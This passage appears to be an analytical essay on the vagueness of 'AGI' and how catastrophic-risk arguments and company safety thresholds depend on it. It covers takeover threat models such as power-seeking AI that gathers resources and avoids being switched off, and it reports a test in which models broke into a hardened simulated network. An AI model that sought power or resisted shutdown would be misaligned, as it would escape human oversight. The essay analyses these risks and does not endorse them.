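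In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from AGI, the vague term was enough to distinguish the idea from spam filters and fraud detectors. Today's systems exceed some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Toner attributes this to the systems' uneven abilities. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

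On this view, the loud disagreement of 2026 is only weak evidence that models are near the border. We would expect more disagreement there, but people also argue more when more money depends on the answer.

The term "AGI" means something even if people can't agree about borderline cases, because there are clear cases on both sides. A pocket calculator isn't AGI on anyone's definition. A system that could do everything the best humans can, learn as quickly as they do and retain what it learned for years would satisfy all the main definitions. Mueller therefore goes too far in a 2024 description of AGI as "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes," quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025).

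But Irving's comparison fits vagueness better than ambiguity, because it assumes that everyone in the car is going to the same place. If one passenger means San Francisco and another means Sacramento, they can travel together for most of the way and then really disagree about whether to stop. Whether the definitions of AGI are that far apart depends on how uneven AI's abilities remain. By the time a system met every definition, it would have caught up with people even at its weakest abilities, so it would probably be far beyond them at its strongest and might be close to superintelligence.

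### Who gains from the answer

People can benefit from either answer. OpenAI and Nvidia gain if the public believes that AGI is here, but a company can also benefit from denying it, because admitting to having built AGI may attract stricter regulation. Aguilera Briones observes that the same firm can take both positions with different audiences. Outside the companies, critics who predicted that language models would never become AGI have reputations to protect, and a group that tests for AGI has more work to do if AGI has not been reached.

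The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that enthusiasts and people who warn of human extinction both help sustain the idea of an AI with supreme capabilities. Their publicity may have that effect, but this isn't evidence that either group is wrong about the technology.

A source that stands to gain from a claim can still be right, and some drugs do work as their makers hope. The source's stake should count against a bare assertion much more than against evidence that others can check. Anthropic had good reason to want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but its motives stopped mattering once others had confirmed the proof.

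People's vested interests matter more when they propose a definition, because there is no proof to check and the choice of definition can decide the answer. Aguilera Briones compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the company it regulates, which people would distrust whatever its technical merits. Aguilera Briones therefore asks who wrote each definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, who can check or appeal the result, and who can change the rule, then reports the answers without combining them into a score or treating a benefit as proof of bad faith.

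Aguilera Briones is especially concerned about countries that regulate AI by definitions written elsewhere. The paper cites an index of nineteen Latin American countries that account for about 6.6% of world output but receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI. Such a country could sensibly adopt a shared definition, as long as it has people who can test the definition, dispute it and refuse later changes. Aguilera Briones discloses a professional interest in the program's adoption, which is a reason to judge the proposal on its arguments.

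### Dropping the term or defining it

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. They object to the goal as well as the word, and describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse.

A stated definition would help with four of these complaints. The first is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they share a goal. The second is bad science, because almost any result can seem to be progress toward AGI if researchers don't say exactly what they expect to find. The third is "generality debt", which means relying on a system's supposed flexibility to put off deciding what it should do. A researcher who sets out to build a system that scores 100 on the Hendrycks tests avoids much of the trouble these three cause. The fourth is that researchers present choices about values as purely technical. A clear definition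 at least makes those choices easier to see.

The remaining two are about who sets the field's goals. Money, fashion or luck can make a goal popular even when it has little merit, and many of the people and academic disciplines that AI affects have no say in the choice. A sharper definition would not solve either problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that even the top universities cannot afford the computing needed for leading research, which leaves the choice of goals largely to companies.

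They also consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition, and concede that some version of it might avoid the traps. But they prefer many specific goals to a single vision, and doubt that careful definitions can overcome the associations of "intelligence" and "generality". The headlines about Brockman's remarks support them on that point. If the field must have a common goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is a good aim, though "benefit" is at least as contested as "AGI".

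Toner recommends replacing "AGI" with whatever suits the speaker's purpose. People who expect AGI to transform the world should name the milestone they have in mind, such as AI that fully automates AI research, adapts as well as a person or no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. People who only mean that AI still has far to go can say so, or use "superintelligence", which she thinks is distant enough to remain useful. A LessWrong user replying under the same title, *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, approves of specific terms because they make a prediction easier to prove wrong, but doubts that superintelligence is so distant in every domain. Musk has already announced that superintelligence has arrived, so the term may soon have the same problem as "AGI".

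There is a reasonable case for keeping "AGI" with a stated definition. Years of forecasts use the word, and nobody can check them without working out what the forecasters meant. Chalmers points out that disputes over words can have serious consequences when the words appear in laws or contracts, or have strong associations, as "torture" does. Lawyers couldn't settle a contract dispute over "AGI" by declaring the term useless. Abandoning the word also might not help much. Toner notes that people responded to general chatbots by coining "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds like the same thing as AGI.

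Even when a claim about AGI comes with a definition, people rarely repeat the two together. A company can explain on page 12 that by AGI it means a system that passes certain tests, and readers of the headline will still picture a machine that can do anything a person can. So when the term isn't needed to interpret an existing document or forecast, it is usually better to say what the system does. A reader can more easily tell what evidence would disprove "Astra can learn an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than most people" than what would disprove "AGI has arrived".

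## How risk arguments depend on an AGI threshold

The term "AGI" appears throughout the past decade's forecasts, pledges and warnings, so anyone who wants to use them has to work out what purpose the term served. Writers on catastrophic risk have usually had an AGI threshold in mind, a point at which a system becomes AGI and the worst dangers begin. They use it to predict when the danger will arrive, to decide when precautions should start, and to identify which systems could cause a catastrophe.

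### Dates, triggers and dangerous systems

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might influence its views on two questions. One question, in the announcement by Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), was how likely it was that someone would develop AGI by January 1, 2043. The question uses the arrival of AGI as a proxy for the start of the danger. A funder needs to estimate when the danger will start, because safety research is of little use if it comes out after the dangerous systems do.

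The contest's other question was how likely an existential catastrophe due to loss of control over an AGI system would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The term "AGI" thus identified which systems were considered dangerous. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another outcome that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

Schukraft and Favaloro called AGI a "notoriously thorny" concept but defined it roughly as AI that people could quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all work of economic or strategic value, at about the cost of a human or less. This definition suits the question of when AGI will arrive better than the question of whether people will lose control of it. A learning procedure that produced a separate specialist for every job, as AlphaZero's did for board games, would seem to qualify even if none of the specialists was general. Such a procedure could transform the economy,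 but it isn't obvious which specialist people would lose control of.

OpenAI made AGI a trigger for precautions in its charter. It promised to help a safety-conscious rival that got close to AGI first, because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed this promise and a cap on shareholders' returns as two ways the company had tried to give itself good incentives.

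The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not repeat the charter's promise (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). In them, OpenAI says that society has to contend with "each successive level of AI capability" and that it expects to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The charter is still on OpenAI's website, so it isn't clear whether the company considers itself bound by it. One advantage of tying a pause to unsolved problems is that nobody has to define AGI first, but somebody still has to decide which problems are serious and what would count as solving them.

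### The half of the formula that drops out

One can split any estimate of the risk into two cases, one in which AGI arrives and one in which it doesn't:

P(C) = P(C given AGI) × P(AGI) + P(C given no AGI) × P(no AGI)

C means that AI causes a catastrophe before a chosen date, and "AGI" means that AGI arrives before that date. This is a basic rule of probability, so it holds for any definition of AGI that stays the same throughout.

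People who reason from an AGI threshold often treat the second term, the risk if AGI doesn't arrive, as zero, usually without deciding to. Suppose (all the numbers here are invented) that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and would then bring a 20% chance of catastrophe. The first term is 5%. If AI systems short of AGI would carry a 2% chance of catastrophe, the second term is 75% × 2%, or 1.5%. The total is 6.5%, so someone who stopped after the first term would miss nearly a quarter of the risk.

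The omission matters less when AGI is almost certain to arrive. If the probability of AGI is 90% and the other figures are unchanged, the first term is 18% and the second is only 0.2%. The omission matters most for near dates and demanding definitions, because AGI probably won't have arrived by then.

Schukraft and Favaloro never claimed that AI short of AGI was harmless. But readers could easily multiply the contest's two answers and take the product for the whole risk from AI, when it would cover only loss of control over an AGI. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in the contest, put the chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe at about 6% if AGI arrived by 2070, and the chance of any AGI-related catastrophe at about 12%. The other 6% came from cases such as AI making other existential risks worse. The 12% still assumes that AGI arrives, so it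 excludes the risk from AI if AGI does not arrive.

The two questions also use different dates. One is about the chance that AGI arrives by 2043, and the other is about the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying these probabilities assumes that early AGI would be as dangerous as late AGI. Early AGI could well be more dangerous, since people would have had less time to prepare.

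### How two definitions turn 5% into 16%

The formula also gives the wrong result when its probabilities come from people who define AGI differently. Suppose Ana and Ben each estimate the chance of AGI by 2030. Ana means a system that beats a typical adult at most short desk tasks, and she gives it an 80% chance. Ben means a system that can do any professional's job for years without extra supervision. He gives that a 25% chance, and thinks it would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe.

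A journalist who multiplies Ana's 80% by Ben's 20% will report a 16% risk of catastrophe, which neither forecaster believes. Ben's own figures give 5%, and Ana hasn't said anything about catastrophe.

| | Chance of AGI by 2030 | Chance of catastrophe given AGI | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's strong definition throughout | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Ana's weak definition throughout | 80% | 6.25% | 5% |
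| Ana's arrival, Ben's danger | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Ben's arrival, Ana's danger | 25% | 6.25% | 1.6% |

If Ben accepts Ana's 80% and thinks that systems which meet only her definition are harmless, he should put the risk given AGI, as she defines it, at 6.25%. All of his 5% total risk then falls within the 80% of cases where she would say AGI had arrived, and 5 divided by 80 is 6.25%. Changing the definition moves risk from one part of the formula to another without changing the total. Mixing definitions can also make the danger look too small, as in the last row.

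If Ben thinks the weaker systems also carry a 2% risk, the total rises by 55% × 2%, or 1.1 percentage points, to 6.1%. His strong definition of AGI puts this extra risk in the second term, which threshold reasoning leaves out, while Ana's weak definition puts it in the first. Someone who ignores everything below the threshold would therefore miss less risk with a weak definition than with a strong one.

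Announcements make this kind of mixing more tempting. Suppose Brockman was right, in some loose sense, that OpenAI had reached AGI in September. Someone who had memorized "20% if AGI comes" might conclude that the risk had jumped to 20% that month. But OpenAI's use of the term is not a good reason to revise a risk estimate, though GPT-6 Astra's capabilities may be.

### Whether a catastrophe needs a general system

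The second term is close to zero if only a general system could cause a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) says people have traditionally assumed something like this, tying existential risk to AGI or superintelligence and picturing it as sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" that add up to something bad.

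Two ideas support the traditional picture: an AI could combine any level of intelligence with any goal, and the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off, are useful for very different goals. In an example attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the job. It would have to seize power plants, run factories and defeat anyone who resisted, so it would need a very wide range of abilities as well as mathematical talent.

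Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, keeps the idea that power helps with almost any goal but assumes less about the system, which needs to have three properties.

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as hacking, persuasion, scientific research or military strategy.
- Agentic planning: it makes plans and carries them out, using a model of the world.
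- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or losing power, about as well as a person could.

The rest of the argument is that developers will have strong reasons to build such systems, and that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive to use. On this argument, some systems will then seek power and do great damage, which could grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070 at 65% and the chance of the whole sequence at about 5%, which implies about 8% if the systems are feasible. A year later he had raised the 5% to more than 10%.

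Carlsmith says explicitly that his argument doesn't require AGI, but it does require some generality. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. A system that understood governments, computers and people well enough to have strategic awareness would know a great deal about the world, but it could still be bad at most jobs. The argument needs broad knowledge and a few very strong skills, which fits a jagged profile.

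A single threshold could both trigger precautions and identify the dangerous systems only if no system below it could cause a catastrophe and every system above it could. Carlsmith had never heard of a good capability threshold that met both conditions, and he doubted that one exists. He chose to include weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening. Generality in the loosest sense clearly fails the second condition, because the chat models of 2023 were general by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition but could not have disempowered anyone.

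The system doesn't even have to plan, according to Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They call an AI technology *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to. They suggest several abilities that might be enough to make a technology prepotent.

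One of Critch and Krueger's examples is a system that copies itself and uses up resources faster than civilization can respond. They compare it to a virus that kills a large animal. The virus isn't more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense. It only has to get past the immune system, which is a narrow problem. Their other examples require much broader abilities. A system that outdid the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers would be AGI on most definitions, and one that persuaded whole nations to give up their resources would have to understand a lot about those nations.

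Critch and Krueger use the virus only to show that a narrow route is possible in principle, and it does show that. The comparison is a weaker guide to how likely that route is, because people, unlike an immune system, can unplug a data center or invent a new kind of defense within days.

Critch and Krueger argue that a prepotent technology would probably kill everyone unless its makers took great care, because people need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the ocean or on Mars. They compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, since people couldn't live on most planets. But developers don't choose systems at random, and Critch and Krueger leave open how much care would be enough.

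Defining prepotence by its effect on the world avoids disputes about which tasks count, but it means testers can't confirm that a system is prepotent without risking the outcome they fear. A system can also become prepotent after its release, so a check on launch day might miss it.

### Catastrophe without any powerful system

Kasirzadeh's own proposal, the accumulative hypothesis, doesn't require any one AI system to be powerful. On this view, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over the years until an otherwise manageable shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

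Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake video and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new ones have appeared. Each of these problems makes the others harder to deal with. For example, a government that nobody trusts will have trouble organizing a response to an epidemic.

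This account also has a threshold, but it is a property of society rather than of an AI system. A power grid running close to its limit can fail when one station goes down, so an engineer predicting such a failure would look at the whole grid and not just at the station. Similarly, AGI's arrival would be neither necessary nor sufficient for the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes. Kasirzadeh says the core argument applies to both general and narrower systems.

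The scenario is a thought experiment and has no probability attached. Its permanence is the hardest part to believe, since societies have recovered from plagues, wars and depressions. But setting the second term of the formula to zero requires confidence that nothing like this collapse can happen, not just that it is unlikely.

Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists who are skeptical of many warnings about AI, reject the threshold for a different reason. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that people who worry about AGI confuse capability with power. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, while power is its ability to change the world around it, which depends on what people connect it to and let it do. A model that writes excellent trading strategies has no power over a bank's money until somebody gives it access to the accounts.

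If that is right, no level of capability makes human control impossible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they expect firms to have strong business reasons to keep AI under supervision. They want regulation to reinforce those reasons where needed.

The distinction is useful but less clear-cut than they suggest, because some capabilities are ways of getting power. A system that can hack into a bank doesn't need anyone to give it access, and a persuasive system could talk an employee into granting it. So as these abilities improve, deciding what to connect a system to gives people less control, though it still gives them some.

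Kapoor and Narayanan also compare AGI with the atomic bomb. An explosion was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because it was unmistakable and had immediate effects. The two expect AGI to have neither feature. They ask why, if AGI is so momentous, it wouldn't be obvious when someone had built it. The disagreement over GPT-6 Astra supports their view that it won't be obvious, as did the disagreement over OpenAI's o3, which the economist Tyler Cowen had called AGI in 2025. But a change can be momentous without having an obvious date. Their own example is the Industrial Revolution, which was remarkable because growth continued for decades, though it averaged less than 3% a year.

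They separate AGI from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and think either could come without the other. They want early warning of self-improvement because it might speed up AI progress enormously. This leaves room for something like a threshold, but one that depends on a single kind of work, AI research.

Despite their reputation as skeptics, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects. They plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want more work on resilience, meaning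 society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. None of these views or plans depends on whether anyone has built AGI. Resilience would also be the obvious defense against Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which society fails because it has become too fragile.

### When "AGI" comes and nothing happens

If AGI is already here and nothing terrible has happened, people may conclude that the fears were overblown. In December 2024, Altman came close to predicting that AGI would arrive without disaster. According to the journalist Alex Heath, he told an audience in New York that OpenAI would reach AGI sooner than most people think and that "it will matter much less." He also said that many safety concerns "don't come at the AGI moment."

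Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* contrasted Altman's 2024 statement about AGI with OpenAI's 2023 statement that AGI would come with "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". The two statements conflict only if "AGI" means the same thing in both. If Altman meant a weaker system in 2024, the dangers OpenAI described in 2023 were no smaller, but they would come from a later system with a different name.

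Likewise, a few uneventful months with a 2026 model that still can't remember what it did last week don't refute a warning about machines that could replace every scientist and soldier. But people who issued the warning should say what kind of system they meant. Otherwise, they can put off testing it forever by declaring each new model too weak to count.

Even when the definitions match, a short period without catastrophe is weak evidence against most predictions of catastrophe, though it is strong evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. Suppose someone thinks two views of a new kind of system are equally likely. On one view, the system brings a 20% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over ten years. On the other, the chance over the same period is 1%. After three uneventful months, their confidence in the more worrying view should fall from 50% to about 49.9%. If the more worrying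 view had instead been that there was a 90% chance of catastrophe within those three months, their confidence in it should fall from 50% to about 9%.

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis without taking over the Earth's resources, which is a partial test of Minsky's example. Any readers who assumed that a machine able to do such mathematics would also be able to take over those resources should now doubt that assumption. But the proof is weak evidence about a system that pursues a goal for months with control over its own money and computers, because Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work.

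Quiet months are even less informative about accumulative risk, because we would expect them early on even if the hypothesis were true. This makes the hypothesis hard to test. Its supporters could help by saying in advance which signs of weakening they expect and by when, such as longer blackouts or slower recovery from cyberattacks.

### Waiting for AGI and trusting narrow systems

People can also go wrong by using a strict definition of AGI and deciding that precautions can wait. A system can fall short of such a definition because of one weak ability and still be dangerous because of a strong one. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that lacked only long-term memory storage would not be AGI, even if it were better than any human at breaking into computer networks. A company that had promised an outside safety review "before AGI" could release that system without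 a review and keep its word.

OpenAI's charter is meant to avoid this delay, since the company would typically start helping a rival up to two years before the rival reached AGI. But the decision then depends on forecasting a loosely defined event. If OpenAI's executives were right in 2026 that the company was at or close to AGI, then rivals with comparable models were presumably within two years of it. Yet OpenAI was still competing hard with them, as Desmarais notes. This did not necessarily break its promise, because OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and had come close to AGI first. A company that has just spent billions of dollars on its own model seems very unlikely to decide that a competitor qualifies.

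Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people will be able to tell only in retrospect whether a system was AGI, because its effects depend so much on how society uses it. They use this argument to calm fears, but if they are right, precautions delayed until people identify AGI will come too late, and people can infer no more about safety from the absence of AGI than from its arrival.

A threshold also encourages people to treat everything below it as safe. Carlsmith notes that a specialized system could still be dangerous if it were very good at hacking and copying itself, or at designing viruses, or if it controlled automated weapons. Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 study in which Collaborations Pharmaceuticals looked at whether machine learning could help design poisons similar to the nerve agent VX. Kasirzadeh reads the study as a warning that such tools, combined with some knowledge of chemistry, make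 weapons easier to develop.

A narrow system can be dangerous without being able to plan an attack, because a person can do the planning. Someone with bad intentions can combine their own general intelligence with the skill of a tool for designing poisons. The chance of catastrophe from narrow systems therefore depends partly on how many people can get hold of them.

### The case for a threshold

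Defenders of an AGI threshold have good reasons to emphasize breadth. A plan to seize power might involve raising money, renting computers, breaking into networks, winning over officials and improvising when somebody notices. A system that can only break into networks needs people for the other four steps. If each step needs one person, and each of the four has an even chance of refusing or giving the plan away, the plan survives only one time in sixteen. A system that can do all five steps itself avoids this risk. The figures are artificial, since conspirators choose people they trust, but conspiracies often fail because somebody talks.

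A broad system can also replace the people who might stop it. A dictator depends on soldiers, engineers and clerks, who can refuse to work. If machines could do all those jobs, such refusals would no longer matter, whether the machines were acting for themselves or for the dictator. A system that had taken power would also need this breadth to keep it. An AI that planned ahead would have good reason not to attack the people who ran its power stations and made its chips until it could manage without them. A program that copied itself blindly wouldn't wait, but it couldn't repair the power stations it had wrecked.

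Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks a system that is skilled at one kind of research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or strategy "seems much less dangerous" than one with all those skills, and could be about as useful for curing cancer. He also allows that a full account of why intelligent machines are dangerous may have to assume they can automate more human abilities than his definition requires. Breadth also helps a system adapt. Defenders change their methods once they notice an attack, and a narrow attacker may then fail, as Deep Blue would on an altered chessboard.

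But the breadth doesn't have to belong to one model. Carlsmith points out that a well-coordinated set of specialized systems can behave much like a single general agent, and Critch and Krueger count any collection of automated decision-makers as one system. A defender of the threshold should therefore apply it to all the systems that a harness or a company connects. Each job that machines take over also removes some people who could have refused, so the argument from breadth better supports the view that danger rises as automation spreads than the view that it begins at one point. The danger could rise steeply near the end, when machines take over the last few essential jobs.

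The other argument for a threshold is that a shared reference point helps people act together. Few companies will slow down alone, and a vague stopping point is hard to agree on. OpenAI's charter refers to a global community working on AGI's challenges, and the term has helped to create one by giving Open Philanthropy a question to ask and thousands of researchers a common subject. A threshold can be useful in this way even if danger doesn't jump when it is crossed, just as eighteen works well enough as a voting age although nobody's judgment suddenly improves at that age.

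Nothing settles whether a system is AGI the way a birth certificate settles whether a person has reached a legal age. The companies that would have to stop on reaching AGI would also have the strongest reasons to deny that they had reached it. An AGI threshold is therefore useful for focusing people's attention on the same problem, but much less useful for holding anyone to a promise.

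## Risk thresholds that do not mention AGI

Anyone who stops treating AGI as the point where danger begins needs another threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues, who defined AGI by the abilities of a well-educated adult, list six other kinds of AI near the end of the same paper that could serve this purpose. Each matters to a society's security or economy and could arrive before or after AGI.

### Six kinds of AI

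| Kind | What it can do | How it differs from AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | needs expert biology and a way to do laboratory work, but little breadth |
| Cyberwarfare AI | plan and carry out complex cyber campaigns against power grids, banks or defense networks | needs far more skill with computers than most educated adults have, but can lack hearing or lasting memory |
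| Self-sustaining AI | run indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence | adds independence from people, and may lack many intellectual abilities |
| Recursive AI | do all the work of AI research and produce much better AI without human input | adds expertise in one field, and may be weak in others |
| Superintelligence | greatly outperform people in virtually all domains of interest | keeps the breadth and adds a much higher level of skill |
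| Replacement AI | do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people | adds physical work and low cost |

A system could score 100 on the Hendrycks tests without meeting any of these thresholds. Few well-educated adults could start a pandemic or shut down a power grid, so matching one of them is not enough to do either. A million copies of such a system, working day and night, might be able to. An AGI that cost $1,000 an hour to run would replace very few workers.

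None of the six had clearly arrived by December 2026. Replacement AI looks the furthest off because it must also do physical work. The closest cases are in cyberattack and AI research, and in each a company has announced that it crossed one of its own thresholds.

### A simulated company network

A capability threshold is a stated level of one dangerous ability at which a developer or government must act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two in each area it tracks. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a kind of danger with no real precedent. For cyberattack, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

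On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating in its *Safety overview* (2026) when it released the model on September 3. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level.

On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published an outside test using a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI built the network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Given only an objective, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both achieved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*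 gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI was watching the network and responding. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it did not give them login credentials. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most real ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI regards the result as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more.

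This is fairly good evidence for OpenAI's rating, because the models were given only an objective and devised their own approach, which is close to the second route to Critical. It is weaker evidence of cyberwarfare AI in the Hendrycks sense, because a campaign against a power grid would meet engineers who notice something is wrong and start disconnecting machines.

Although the threshold covers only one ability, the models that crossed it are general. The Decoder reports in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that AISI has found skill at cyberattack increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. Anyone forecasting cyber risk therefore still has to follow general progress, even if they never use the term "AGI".

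A fixed test can also become outdated quickly. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an earlier, easier AISI network in the spring, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup, and the trend seems likely to lead to even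 faster progress.

On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because a company can meet the threshold through its overall progress, regardless of whether any single model does. Applying this test requires judging how fast a company is progressing and why, but not what kind of intelligence a system has.

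METR had just spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. People were still in control of the research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

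Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Those estimates may be far too high. Even if they are accurate, they don't imply 12 times the progress, because researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run.

It is less clear when Anthropic crossed the threshold. In August it reported that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against this. Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the November findings that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

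A numerical threshold can still have borderline cases. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate, and it can't matter much to anyone's safety. But the researchers could at least argue about a measurement, and a better measurement would narrow their disagreement.

The choice of threshold matters more than the exact estimate of the speedup. OpenAI would rate its own research Critical if AI produced a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept this up for several months. The top of METR's range for Anthropic is a threefold speedup, well short of that fivefold threshold. OpenAI would also rate its research Critical if an AI agent outperformed the best research scientists. Recursive AI, which needs no human input, is further off still. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as writing in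 September that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today".

Anthropic deliberately set an early threshold. It has warned investors that its evidence comes from indicators that lag behind the research, so a company that waited for proof of a doubling might get that proof only after the faster models existed.

### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are the clearest example of narrow systems that could be dangerous. They learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and they generate new sequences or structures. They can't hold a conversation or plan a project, so they are far from AGI by any definition.

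In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies concluded that no AI-enabled biological tool could then design a new virus from scratch, largely because suitable training data did not exist. Anyone with a design would still need the skill and equipment to make the virus. That assessment is well over a year old, and the tools have improved since. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, rated 57 leading tools and placed 13 in its category of greatest concern. Eight of those were fully open for anyone to download.

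These tools are not pandemic AI, which must produce a pathogen as well as engineer one. General models pose a different problem because they can explain things to people who lack training. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger Anthropic's stronger safeguards, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Design tools and general models could make up for each other's weaknesses, so testing each alone may understate the risk. An AGI threshold would not cover the design tools at all. Nor would the big AI companies' frameworks, because many of the tools come from universities.

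### What a company must do at a threshold

Each company's framework names an ability, describes how the company will judge whether a model has it, and sets out a response. The table gives one example from each. Google DeepMind's example comes from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company | Ability | How the company judges it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical cyberattack | tests of the model with tools, plus expert assessment | halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
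| Anthropic | doubling the pace of AI progress | trends in results, and forecasts | closer monitoring of its own research, stronger security and tests of alignment |
| Google DeepMind | manipulating people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings | early-warning tests that raise an alert before a model reaches the level | security against theft, and an internal review of the safety case before release |

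OpenAI's response looks the strictest on paper, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that the company had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. It had to work this out in August 2026, when it already had such a model. OpenAI paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also began rewriting the framework.

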